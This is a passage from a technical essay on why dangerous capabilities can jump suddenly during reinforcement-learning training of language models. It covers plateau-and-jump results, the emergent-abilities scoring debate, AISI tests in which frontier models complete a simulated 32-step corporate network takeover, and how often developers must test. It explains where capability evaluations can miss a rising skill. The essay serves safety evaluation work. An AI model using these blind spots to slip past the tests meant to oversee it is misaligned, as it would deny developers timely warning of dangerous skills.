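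Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a Pass@128 of 0%, meaning it solved none of the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. One of its failed programs rejected every tape that began with red, although the sequence it was meant to find could have come later. The team trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles, tested it on 100, and tried three ways of rewarding it.

With pass/fail reward alone, every answer scored zero, so training stalled.

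The model did start to improve when it was rewarded with partial credit, the share of tapes that a program sorted correctly. Even a program that rejects every robot earns some partial credit, because it is right about each tape that lacks the sequence. But this reward levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test.

Training succeeded when it began with a warm-up on partial credit and then switched to pass/fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, the full-pass rate (the share of programs that passed every test) stayed below 1%. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model could also solve the test puzzles.

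The team reports that 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 chips, so the plateau lasted around 32 hours and used about 520 GPU-hours. A developer who fitted a log-sigmoid or log-linear curve to the first 400 of those steps would have forecast a full-pass rate close to zero.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", but the word usually describes something slightly different. In the textbook account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model that groks first fits its training examples almost perfectly and only much later does well on new ones. In DELTA, the success rate on the training puzzles was itself near zero until the jump, so a developer who watched for grokking by looking for a gap between training and test scores would not have found one.

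### Other models, other tasks and a later collapse

The pattern appeared again when the team trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on the same puzzles. It also appeared when they trained the Qwen model on REGEX, a set of Manufactoria puzzles that involve matching more general patterns.

BouncingSim is the most useful replication for a safety team because it needed no staged reward. In its tasks, the model writes a program that calculates where a bouncing object will be at a given time. The training set mixed six families of basic problems, with 1,000 from each. Only full passes earned reward, since the model could already solve a few of the problems. The pass rate on the training problems stayed near zero until around step 200, then jumped to about 70%.

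The model also improved on problems it had not trained on. On some new combinations, such as a container that both rotates and moves, it went from near zero to between 60% and 70%. On harder versions of the training problems, the gains shrank to 50–75% at the next level of difficulty and to single digits two levels above that. If a dangerous skill jumped this way, some related skills would probably jump with it.

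A model can lose a skill it gained in a jump. On REGEX, the pass rate eventually collapsed as training continued after the jump. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a milder version in ordinary RL on mathematics and science problems. By the second pass through the training data, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but by the twentieth pass it could no longer solve some of them. A developer who tests only the final model could therefore miss a skill that an intermediate checkpoint had.

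The DELTA runs were artificial, which limits how far their results apply to frontier training. The HAS run concentrated on a single family of puzzles, and the jump came only after the team had staged the rewards by hand. Frontier runs spread compute over many kinds of task, although their developers also use partial-credit signals.

The team's failures are just as informative:

- On the harder PREPEND family, the model has to put colours at the front of the tape using parts that can only add to the end. Partial credit rose modestly and levelled off, and the full-pass rate never left zero.
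- Instead of a warm-up, the team tried training on easier families first. REGEX and COMPR, which is about comparing numbers, are about equally difficult. Training on REGEX led to near-complete mastery of HAS, while training on COMPR led to a plateau at a low score.
- Saving the model's successful answers and reusing them in later steps brought the jump forward, but the climb afterwards was slower.

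Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between REGEX and COMPR to the kind of reasoning involved, since REGEX and HAS both require finding patterns. They offered this explanation after the result, and nobody could have predicted which family would unlock HAS from the families' difficulty alone.

### A toy model of the wait

A very simple model of RL, which leaves out almost everything about a real language model, reproduces both the plateau and the jump. Let a single adjustable number, θ, determine the probability p of success on one task:

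p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Plain gradient ascent changes θ in proportion to how much a small change in θ would raise p, which is p(1 − p). The same factor converts the change in θ back into a change in p, so it appears twice:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

This is the Berkeley team's equation for choosing a strategy, with the constant set to 1. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derived the same dependence on p for simple RL problems and traced it to the model generating its own training data. In supervised learning, where the model trains on supplied correct answers, the equation loses one factor of p and becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)².

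Solving both equations gives the time needed for each stage.

| Rise in success rate | Time with RL | Time with supplied answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 13.3 |

With RL, the model's success rate is below 1% for 88% of the whole period and between 10% and 90% for only 2.6% of it. In the equation, growth speeds up smoothly because each success makes further successes more likely, but on a chart scaled from 0% to 100%, the early growth is invisible and the end looks like a jump.

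When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1, so dp/dt is close to p² and 1/p falls by about one per unit of time. The plateau therefore lasts about 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting success rate, so it is about ten times as long for a model that starts at 0.01% as for one that starts at 0.1%. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, for some problems with K possible actions, gradient ascent stays stuck for a time proportional to K. This supports the 1/p₀ scaling, because p₀ is 1/K when the model starts by choosing evenly among K actions and only one is right.

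The plateau can last much longer in a real model, which has many ways to be wrong. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) analyse models that initially strongly prefer one inferior action. Learning can at first reinforce that action and make the best one even less likely, so escaping the preference can take exponentially long. In that case, the success rate falls before it rises.

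The toy model also assumes an unlimited number of attempts at each step. The DELTA runs used 768 answers per step, so a model with a 0.01% success rate would produce one success every 13 steps on average. Chance then strongly affects when learning starts, so two otherwise identical runs could jump at different times.

### Plateaus in mixed training runs

Developers normally train on problems of many difficulties at once, and success on easy problems can raise the starting success rate on harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies when this prevents a plateau, by analysing a one-layer network that can already carry out each step of a problem and has to learn through RL which step comes next. For a problem with L steps, the success rate is approximately Δ^L, where Δ measures how strongly the network favours the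 right step over a random wrong one.

The table gives the results for problems of 5 and 35 steps, two lengths the team used in an experiment. It assumes the same Δ for both, which favors the longer problem because a longer problem has more wrong steps to choose from.

| Δ | Success on 5 steps | Success on 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.04% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 70% |

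The learning signal from problems of length L is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ). Short problems provide a strong signal early, but it fades as Δ approaches 1. If the next length is only moderately longer, it starts to provide a signal before the short problems' signal fades. If it is far longer, the network has to improve Δ using the fading signal from problems it has almost mastered, and success on the longer problems stays near zero until Δ has slowly risen far enough. In the team's experiment with lengths 5 and 35, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout. With lengths 5, 15 and 45, the network progressed from each length to the next.

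Huang and colleagues then trained two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers, measuring difficulty by the number of digits. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one length at a time, it passed 90% accuracy on three-digit and four-digit numbers within 100 steps, but scored zero on five-digit numbers for all 1,000 steps. They also trained the models on mixtures of lengths. When the gaps between lengths were small, as in a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the length below it. With large gaps, such as 4, 10 and 18 digits, the middle length went through a long plateau and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

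These experiments varied only the length of the problems, and the larger model had 4 billion parameters. Hard problems in real training also differ from easy ones in other ways, as the team acknowledges, and nobody has published a comparable study of a frontier-scale run. Still, the results suggest that a developer should check whether the training mix includes tasks of gradually increasing difficulty leading up to the dangerous skill. If it does, the skill is more likely to rise early and gradually. If some intermediate tasks are missing, the skill may stay at zero until the developer adds them, so adding them is a reason to test again soon.

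### What a score of zero rules out

Sun and colleagues' starting model failed a puzzle 128 times in a row, but its true success rate could still have been above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 3/n. With 95% confidence, 128 straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 2.3%.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
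|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the first row, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all eight initial attempts. During RL, the cumulative share solved at least once rose steadily to about 65%. The model may have been able to solve many of these problems from the start, so studies that call a problem unsolved after a handful of attempts may underestimate what the model could already do.

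A model that fails one HAS puzzle 128 times could still have a success rate of up to 2.3% on that puzzle. If it failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, the 12,800 failures together would limit its average success rate to about 0.02%. In the toy model, a rate of 2.3% means a wait of about 43 time units, and a rate of 0.02% means more than 4,000. Most dangerous-capability tests use only a few long tasks, so a developer who relies on them is usually closer to the single-puzzle case.

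In the toy model, n failures in a row imply a wait of at least about n/3 time units. This lower bound is the only reassurance a developer can get from a score of zero, and it is not very useful until there have been many attempts. To convert time units into GPU-hours, the developer would also have to know how fast the model learns the task, which can't be estimated from zeros.

A score of zero can also result from the test conditions. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised the length limit for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems it counted as hard fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.

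### Signals that move before the pass rate

In the toy model, 1/p falls along a straight line while p is small, and that line reaches zero at about the time of the jump. This suggests plotting 1/p instead of p once there are a few successes to count. The table shows a model that starts at p = 0.1% and is tested on 16,000 attempts, the number Khatri and colleagues used, at each doubling of time.

| Time | Success rate | 1/p | Expected successes |
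|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.11% | 875 | 18 |
| 250 | 0.13% | 751 | 21 |
| 500 | 0.20% | 501 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 10.4% | 10 | about 1,660 |

A count of 18 varies by about 4 by chance, so the rise from 18 to 21 could be noise. By time 500 the increase is clear, and extending a line through the values of 1/p puts the jump near time 1,000. A developer who waited for the next doubling of time to test again would be testing just as the jump happened. With 128 attempts instead of 16,000, the test at time 500 would have about a 77% chance of showing no successes.

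This method works only if real training resembles the toy model. Mei and Osband's analysis is a reason for doubt, because 1/p would rise at first if a wrong answer were becoming more likely. A flat or worsening trend is therefore weak evidence that no jump is coming.

Partial credit is easier to measure because nearly every attempt earns some, but it was a poor predictor in DELTA. It rose and levelled off on both HAS and PREPEND, but only HAS jumped during the experiment, long afterwards. A developer looking only at partial credit could not have told the two families apart. Partial credit would be more informative if it measured how reliably the model carries out each necessary step, like Δ in Huang and colleagues' analysis. In the break-in example, the developer could test separately whether the model finds a flaw, writes working code to exploit it and gets past the system's defences. If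 each of these is improving, the success rate for the whole attack can rise steeply.

Pass@N with a large N can also rise when the pass rate does not. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training only on hard problems steadily raised Pass@128 on problems that the base model could not solve, but prolonged training lowered the overall pass rate because the model forgot how to solve easier problems.

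A developer can sometimes measure a small probability without waiting for a success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how often a finished model would produce harmful answers when given far more prompts than they had tested. They calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which can reveal rates far too low to detect by sampling. They found that, for the most effective prompts, the negative logarithm of the success probability follows a power law in the number of prompts.

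Suppose the best of 100 prompts succeeds 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 succeeds 0.1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 should succeed about 0.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2%. Using 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the team came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of its misuse forecasts.

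The method extrapolates over the number of prompts for a fixed model, and the team did not test it over training. A developer could still adapt it by calculating, at each checkpoint, how likely the model is to write a known working solution. But a hard task usually has many working solutions, and the probability of any one of them can be tiny even when the model often succeeds in other ways. A tenfold error in the estimated probability would also be serious, because in the toy model it changes the predicted wait tenfold.

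Other researchers look for signals inside the failed answers. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 mathematics problems for ten steps. They compared the model's uncertainty about the next token in the first fifth of an answer with its uncertainty over the whole answer. In failed answers, early uncertainty tended to be higher relative to the whole answer if the model solved the problem soon afterwards.

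The evidence for a practical warning is thin. In one of the team's continuations from the same checkpoint, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went the other way. Some of those changes must be due to chance, because the team counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% would count as unsolved 53% of the time and change status at about half of all tests.

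Changes inside the network may give earlier notice of a jump. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that a capability can appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually, and concludes that behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a study of pretraining, finds that the step at which a capability appears is random, even between runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Its experiments also drew out a capability before it arose naturally by altering a few attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. The timing of a jump in one run is therefore a poor guide to its timing in the next, but the network may contain signs of the capability beforehand.

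In a single-author preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) claims to have predicted when a capability would emerge in individual runs of small models. Howe also built 33 models that could not acquire the capability, to count false alarms. The best rule based on training loss gave a median of only 50 steps' notice. On DELTA's hardware, 50 steps take less than four hours, which is too little time for a full test.

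The most direct way to find out whether a model is close to learning a skill is to train a copy of it on that skill. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) did this with short RL runs on school-level arithmetic, starting from pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. An early checkpoint gained only 0.4 points. A later one scored just 2.5% before the RL runs but gained 79.5 points on average, so a developer who had looked only at its initial score would have badly underestimated how close it was to learning the skill.

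Arithmetic is far easier to probe than a long attack on a computer system, and a probe that fails may have been too short. In the toy model, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 90% takes more than 1,000 time units with RL but only about 18 with training on correct answers. Fine-tuning a copy on worked solutions to the dangerous task could therefore reveal a skill much earlier than the main run would. The copy would then have the skill, so the developer would need the stronger safeguards in place before starting the probe.

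## Why an average can rise smoothly while one capability jumps

In the DELTA runs, success on one family of puzzles jumped after a long plateau, while mathematics scores in larger runs rose smoothly. Both can happen in the same run, because a benchmark score averages hundreds of problems and a dangerous skill may affect only a few of them. The length of a task and the way testers score it can also make steady progress look like a jump.

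### Averaging over many skills

Suppose a benchmark tests 100 skills equally, and a model learns each skill all at once, at points evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from 10 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The average score rises 25 points with every tenfold increase in compute, from 25% at 100 GPU-hours to 75% at 10,000, although no skill improves gradually. The model gains a skill each time compute grows by about 10%, and each one adds a single point to the average, which is too little to stand out on a chart.

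A developer could use this line to predict how many skills the model will learn before the next test, but not which ones. At 10,000 GPU-hours, 25 skills are still missing, and the model learns 7 or 8 of them in the next doubling of compute. If breaking into computer systems is one of the 25, and each is equally likely to be learned next, there is about a 30% chance that the model learns it before 20,000 GPU-hours. Learning it would raise the average by one point. Khatri and colleagues allowed a margin of two points for their fitted ceilings, so a change of that size would look like noise.

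The average can also follow an S-shaped curve when each problem improves all at once, if the switching points cluster around the middle of the logarithmic axis and thin out on both sides. If they follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the average exactly matches the log-sigmoid formula that Khatri and colleagues used. A good fit to the average therefore can't show whether individual problems improve gradually or all at once. The developer can check this without generating more answers by plotting each validation problem separately, since Khatri and colleagues' kind of test already produces 16 answers to each one.

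This also helps explain why the Berkeley team could forecast the average of five benchmarks more accurately than some of the individual scores. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* attributes the uneven individual curves to noisy training, but a few skills appearing suddenly at different times would also make them uneven.

### Long chains of steps

A computer attack consists of many steps, and the attacker usually has to get all of them right. The success rates of the steps multiply, as in Huang and colleagues' multi-step problems. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q, independently of the others, it completes a 32-step attack with probability q³². The table also gives the average number of steps completed, assuming each attempt ends at the first failure.

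| Success per step | Average steps completed | Full attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 of 32 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 of 32 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 of 32 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 of 32 | 73% |

Improving the skill needed for each step by 9 points raises full completion by 70 points. A developer who tested the steps separately would see only a slight improvement in a model that was already good.

How sudden the jump is depends on how quickly the errors shrink. Between the first row and the last, the error per step falls from 10% to 1%. If every doubling of compute halved the error, this would take a little over three doublings. If the error shrank as slowly as in Tan and colleagues' mathematics runs, where a tenfold increase in compute removed about a fifth of the mistakes, it would take about ten tenfold increases. A long chain of steps can therefore produce a jump only if the error per step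 is already falling quickly.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. A model might always succeed at 31 of the steps but succeed at the other only 10% of the time. Its average success per step is 97%, from which the formula gives a full completion rate of 40%, but the true rate is 10%. If the model then learns to complete the hard step 90% of the time, full completion jumps from 10% to 90%, while average success per step rises by less than three percentage points. Agents can also recover from a mistake by trying another route, so errors reduce full completion less than the formula implies.

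Long chains can also cause plateaus like DELTA's when only complete attacks earn a reward. At 80% success per step, the model completes the full attack 0.08% of the time, or less than once on average in a batch of 768 attempts.

### All-or-nothing scores and the emergent-abilities debate

Researchers had already argued about sudden gains in pretraining, based on comparisons of models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, including a test of short sums. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to rise above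 that level.

A plateau in a capability is not necessarily its limit. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without such a change, after roughly eight times as much training compute.

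Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring could partly explain why a capability appears to jump. If a test gives marks only for an exact match with a long answer, small improvements in each part don't raise the score until the whole answer is right. For six of the tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. The loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores had not moved. They considered the scoring explanation incomplete because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the answer isn't made up of parts.

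Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. Their formula is the same as the one for the 32-step attack:

chance of an exact match ≈ (chance that each token is correct)^L

The chance of getting each token right can improve smoothly with model size, while the chance of an exact match, which requires all L tokens in the answer to be right, stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

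"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy on long answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. Testing on more questions showed that even the small models had low but above-chance exact-match accuracy. Their accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the length of the answer, as expected when every token must be correct.

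The jump also looked sharper because there were few data points. OpenAI offered four sizes of the model at the time, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Any rise between those two would look sudden, and a developer who left a 26-fold gap between evaluation checkpoints would see the same effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scores. One gives a mark for an exact match and the other for ranking the correct multiple-choice option first. The second score can also make results on classification tasks jump. A model may gain nothing by raising the probability of the correct option from 20% to 45%, then earn the full mark when a further small rise puts that option ahead of the leading wrong one. On LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared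 when the team used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" creates a jump on purpose through the choice of score. In a set of small image-reconstruction networks, error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images reconstructed to within a chosen error limit rose abruptly. The paper argues that some reported cases of emergence came from the choice of score, but doesn't claim that real emergence is impossible.

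The quantization model is another way to reconcile the two patterns, and a more detailed version of the 100-skills example. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn knowledge in indivisible pieces, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. If the kth piece is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then the loss remaining after the network has learned n pieces is proportional to n^−α. This is a smooth power law, like those measured in pretraining, even though the network learns each piece all at once.

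To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the total loss fell smoothly.

The results were less tidy for real language. The team tested Pythia models ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of text. Loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but more often it improved at several, possibly because predicting most words draws on many pieces of knowledge. They acknowledged that smooth underlying learning might be a simpler assumption, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one model of each size. *Neural Dynamics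 as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues have since split the loss of language models by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

If the quantization model were right, a developer could forecast when a skill will appear from how often it is useful in training. In the model's simplest version, a skill that helps with one problem in 1,000 takes ten times as many training steps to learn as one that helps with one in 100. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, so its forecasts would tend to be too late, which is more dangerous for a safety team than being too early. The model also treats skills as independent, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that some may depend on others.

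*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the model to argue that training repeatedly on the same text does not create new rare skills. This argument fits He and colleagues' results for new environments.

### What survived the change of score

Later work found jumps that remain even with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve when pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is closer to a developer's situation than comparing finished models, since it concerns progress during training.

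*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, and tested them on problems of unfamiliar length. The results fell into two clusters, even when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), also a study of small models, reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

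*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however performance is scored. This is a sound objection to the claim that all emergence is an artifact of the metric, but it has little bearing on jumps within an RL run, because RL does not normally add layers.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents emergent abilities as contested. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, considers the argument over scores irrelevant, because complex systems can acquire properties that nobody could derive from their parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* offers a more practical standard for scheduling tests. It treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump remains when researchers change the score, the subset of problems and the prompt, and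 if they can find a mechanism for it inside the network.

The argument that sudden capability jumps are a mirage created by coarse scoring applies only partly to RL. In pretraining, the model receives a correction on every token, so it can keep improving while its exact-match score stays at zero. In RL with pass/fail reward, a model that fails every attempt has nothing to learn from, so a finer score may also show no progress.

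### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured a chain of this kind in "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network attack with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

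In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10.

These are different models or checkpoints, and their RL compute is not published, so we can't plot their skill against compute. We also can't tell whether more RL, different training data or something else produced the gains. The results do show how the same models look under two kinds of score.

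| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | not stated in AISI's text | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed about a third more steps on average than Opus 4.6. It also completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which Opus 4.6 never did. Those three attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed in total, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged only about 18 steps. Most of the rise in the average therefore came from the complete attacks. A few difficult steps in the middle of the attack could produce this pattern, with attempts either stopping there or continuing to the end.

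Ten attempts per model are too few to estimate the completion rate precisely. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would still beat the older one by at least the observed margin nearly one time in five. If Opus 4.6 had a true completion rate of 20%, it would fail all ten attempts about one time in nine. The average number of steps completed is more stable because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

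AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", is modelled on industrial control systems. The first Mythos checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had cautioned that the first result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. A model can therefore score zero on the full chain and still be skilled at the later steps. Testers can check for this by starting some attempts partway through the attack.

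Even AISI's aggregate measure did not stay on trend. It estimates the task length, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time within a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. These doubling times are in calendar time, so they can't be converted into RL compute. The measure was also near its ceiling, since Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

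### The score that a capability threshold resembles

A task-level score, such as the share of attacks a model completes, resembles a capability threshold much more closely than an average does. Someone who wants to take over a network gains little from a model that can do only half of the attack, and a single skill such as breaking into networks has little effect on a model's average over 100 skills.

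The completion rate is still an imperfect measure of whether a model has crossed the threshold. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. But the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt probably understated the model's ability, since its performance was still rising at that limit. A threshold of 50% per attempt could also be reached too late, since a model that completes 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

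Scores on single tasks can also mislead. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate the risk. At the time of testing, however, they are more likely to overestimate it, because the model cannot yet combine its skills. They would underestimate it later if the model learned to combine those skills while its single-task scores barely changed.

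Step scores are therefore better suited to an action threshold than to the capability threshold. In the 32-step example, the model completes 10% of full attacks when it succeeds at about 93% of steps, and 50% when it succeeds at about 98%. A developer who waited for single-step tests to show 98% would need to distinguish that reliably from 93%, which takes hundreds of step attempts rather than ten full attacks.

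## Calculating the distance between evaluations and the safety margin

An action threshold protects a developer only if the score cannot rise from just below it to past the capability threshold before the next test result arrives. The gap between the two thresholds must therefore be at least as large as the most the score can rise in that time. The log-sigmoid curve puts a limit on this rise.

### The largest gain between two tests

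Khatri and colleagues do not derive this limit, but it follows from their formula. The figures below are therefore calculations, not measurements.

On their curve, the gain already made divided by the gain still to come equals (C/Cmid)^B. When compute grows by a factor of k, this ratio grows by a factor of k^B. The score rises most when the two tests lie at equal distances on either side of the midpoint on a logarithmic axis, at Cmid/√k and Cmid × √k. The model has then completed 1/(1 + k^(B/2)) of its climb at the earlier test and k^(B/2)/(1 + k^(B/2)) at the later one. The difference between the two is the largest possible gain:

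largest gain = (A − R0) × (k^(B/2) − 1) / (k^(B/2) + 1)

In the worked example, the starting pass rate is 20%, the ceiling is 60%, the midpoint is 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 2. With a test at every doubling of GPU-hours, the largest possible gain between consecutive tests occurs when they fall at about 7,100 and 14,100 GPU-hours. The score rises from 33.3% to 46.7%, a gain of 13.3 points, or a third of the 40 points the model can gain in the whole run.

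The table gives this share for B = 2 and for the lowest and highest values of B that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their large runs. The last column shows the gain in points, assuming a constant rise of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is Ord's estimate for OpenAI's models.

| Interval multiple k | B = 1.09 | B = 2 | B = 2.44 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11% of the range | 20% | 24% | 2.6 points |
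| 2 | 19% | 33% | 40% | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 36% | 60% | 69% | 9.0 points |
| 6 | 45% | 71% | 80% | 11.7 points |

With B = 2, a developer who tests only after each sixfold increase in compute could miss 71% of the model's total gain in the run.

The shares apply to the range from R0 to A, and the developer does not know A until the curve starts to flatten, so the cautious choice is to assume that A is 100%. A model that starts at 20% then has 80 points to gain, and one doubling could add 27 points with B = 2 or 32 points with B = 2.44. The hypothetical break-in model in the first section gained far less, at 10 points per doubling.

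### Why the straight line gives a much smaller answer

In the worked example, the S-curve allows a gain of 13 points per doubling of compute, while the straight line allows only 4.5. At its midpoint, the S-curve rises by about 0.58 × B × (A − R0) points per tenfold increase in compute. In the example that is 46 points, three times Ord's 15.

The two formulas do not contradict each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses a line to approximate the S-curve around one point of a run, whereas Ord's line probably joins several runs and smooths over the steep middle of each.

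The two formulas give similar results when both are based on the same run. In the Berkeley team's run on mathematics and programming, the model started at 14.3% on the 2024 AIME, and the fitted curve had a ceiling of 46.6% and B = 1.56. The S-curve gives a gain of at most 8.5 points per doubling, compared with 6.6 for the fitted line. For a fourfold increase, the S-curve gives at most 15.9 points and the fitted line gives 13.2.

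The slope also varies widely between benchmarks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* lists fitted slopes for five benchmarks in two runs of one base model. Converted to points per tenfold increase, they range from about 3 for programming to 22 for the 2024 AIME. A default of 15 would have been too low for the steepest.

The S-curve formula is therefore the right one for scheduling tests within a run, as long as the recipe stays the same. The line is good enough for a short step when the developer has just measured the slope in the same run. Even then, it can underestimate gains early on, because the S-curve is shallow at first and then steepens. The example model gains 5.6 points between 2,500 and 5,000 GPU-hours and 12 points in the next doubling. A developer who extended the line would expect another 5.6 points, less than half of the actual rise.

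### Choosing the interval from the gain a developer can accept

A developer can also start from the largest acceptable gain and work back to the interval. If g is that gain as a share of the range from R0 to A, the formula becomes:

k = ((1 + g) / (1 − g))^(2/B)

To keep every gain within 10% of the range when B = 2, k must be 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. The next table shows how many tests each choice requires in a run from 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours, not counting a test at the start.

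| Largest gain between tests | k (with B = 2) | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the range | 1.22 | 21 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 33% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 3 |
| 71% | 6 | 2 |

Cutting the possible gain from 60% to 10% takes seven times as many tests. The number of tests depends on B, which the developer has to estimate. For a limit of 10%, the run needs about 11 tests if B is 1.09 and about 26 if B is 2.44.

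On the 80 chips of Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, a schedule with k = 1.22 places the second test about four hours after the first, which is less time than even a quick test takes. The last interval lasts nine and a half days.

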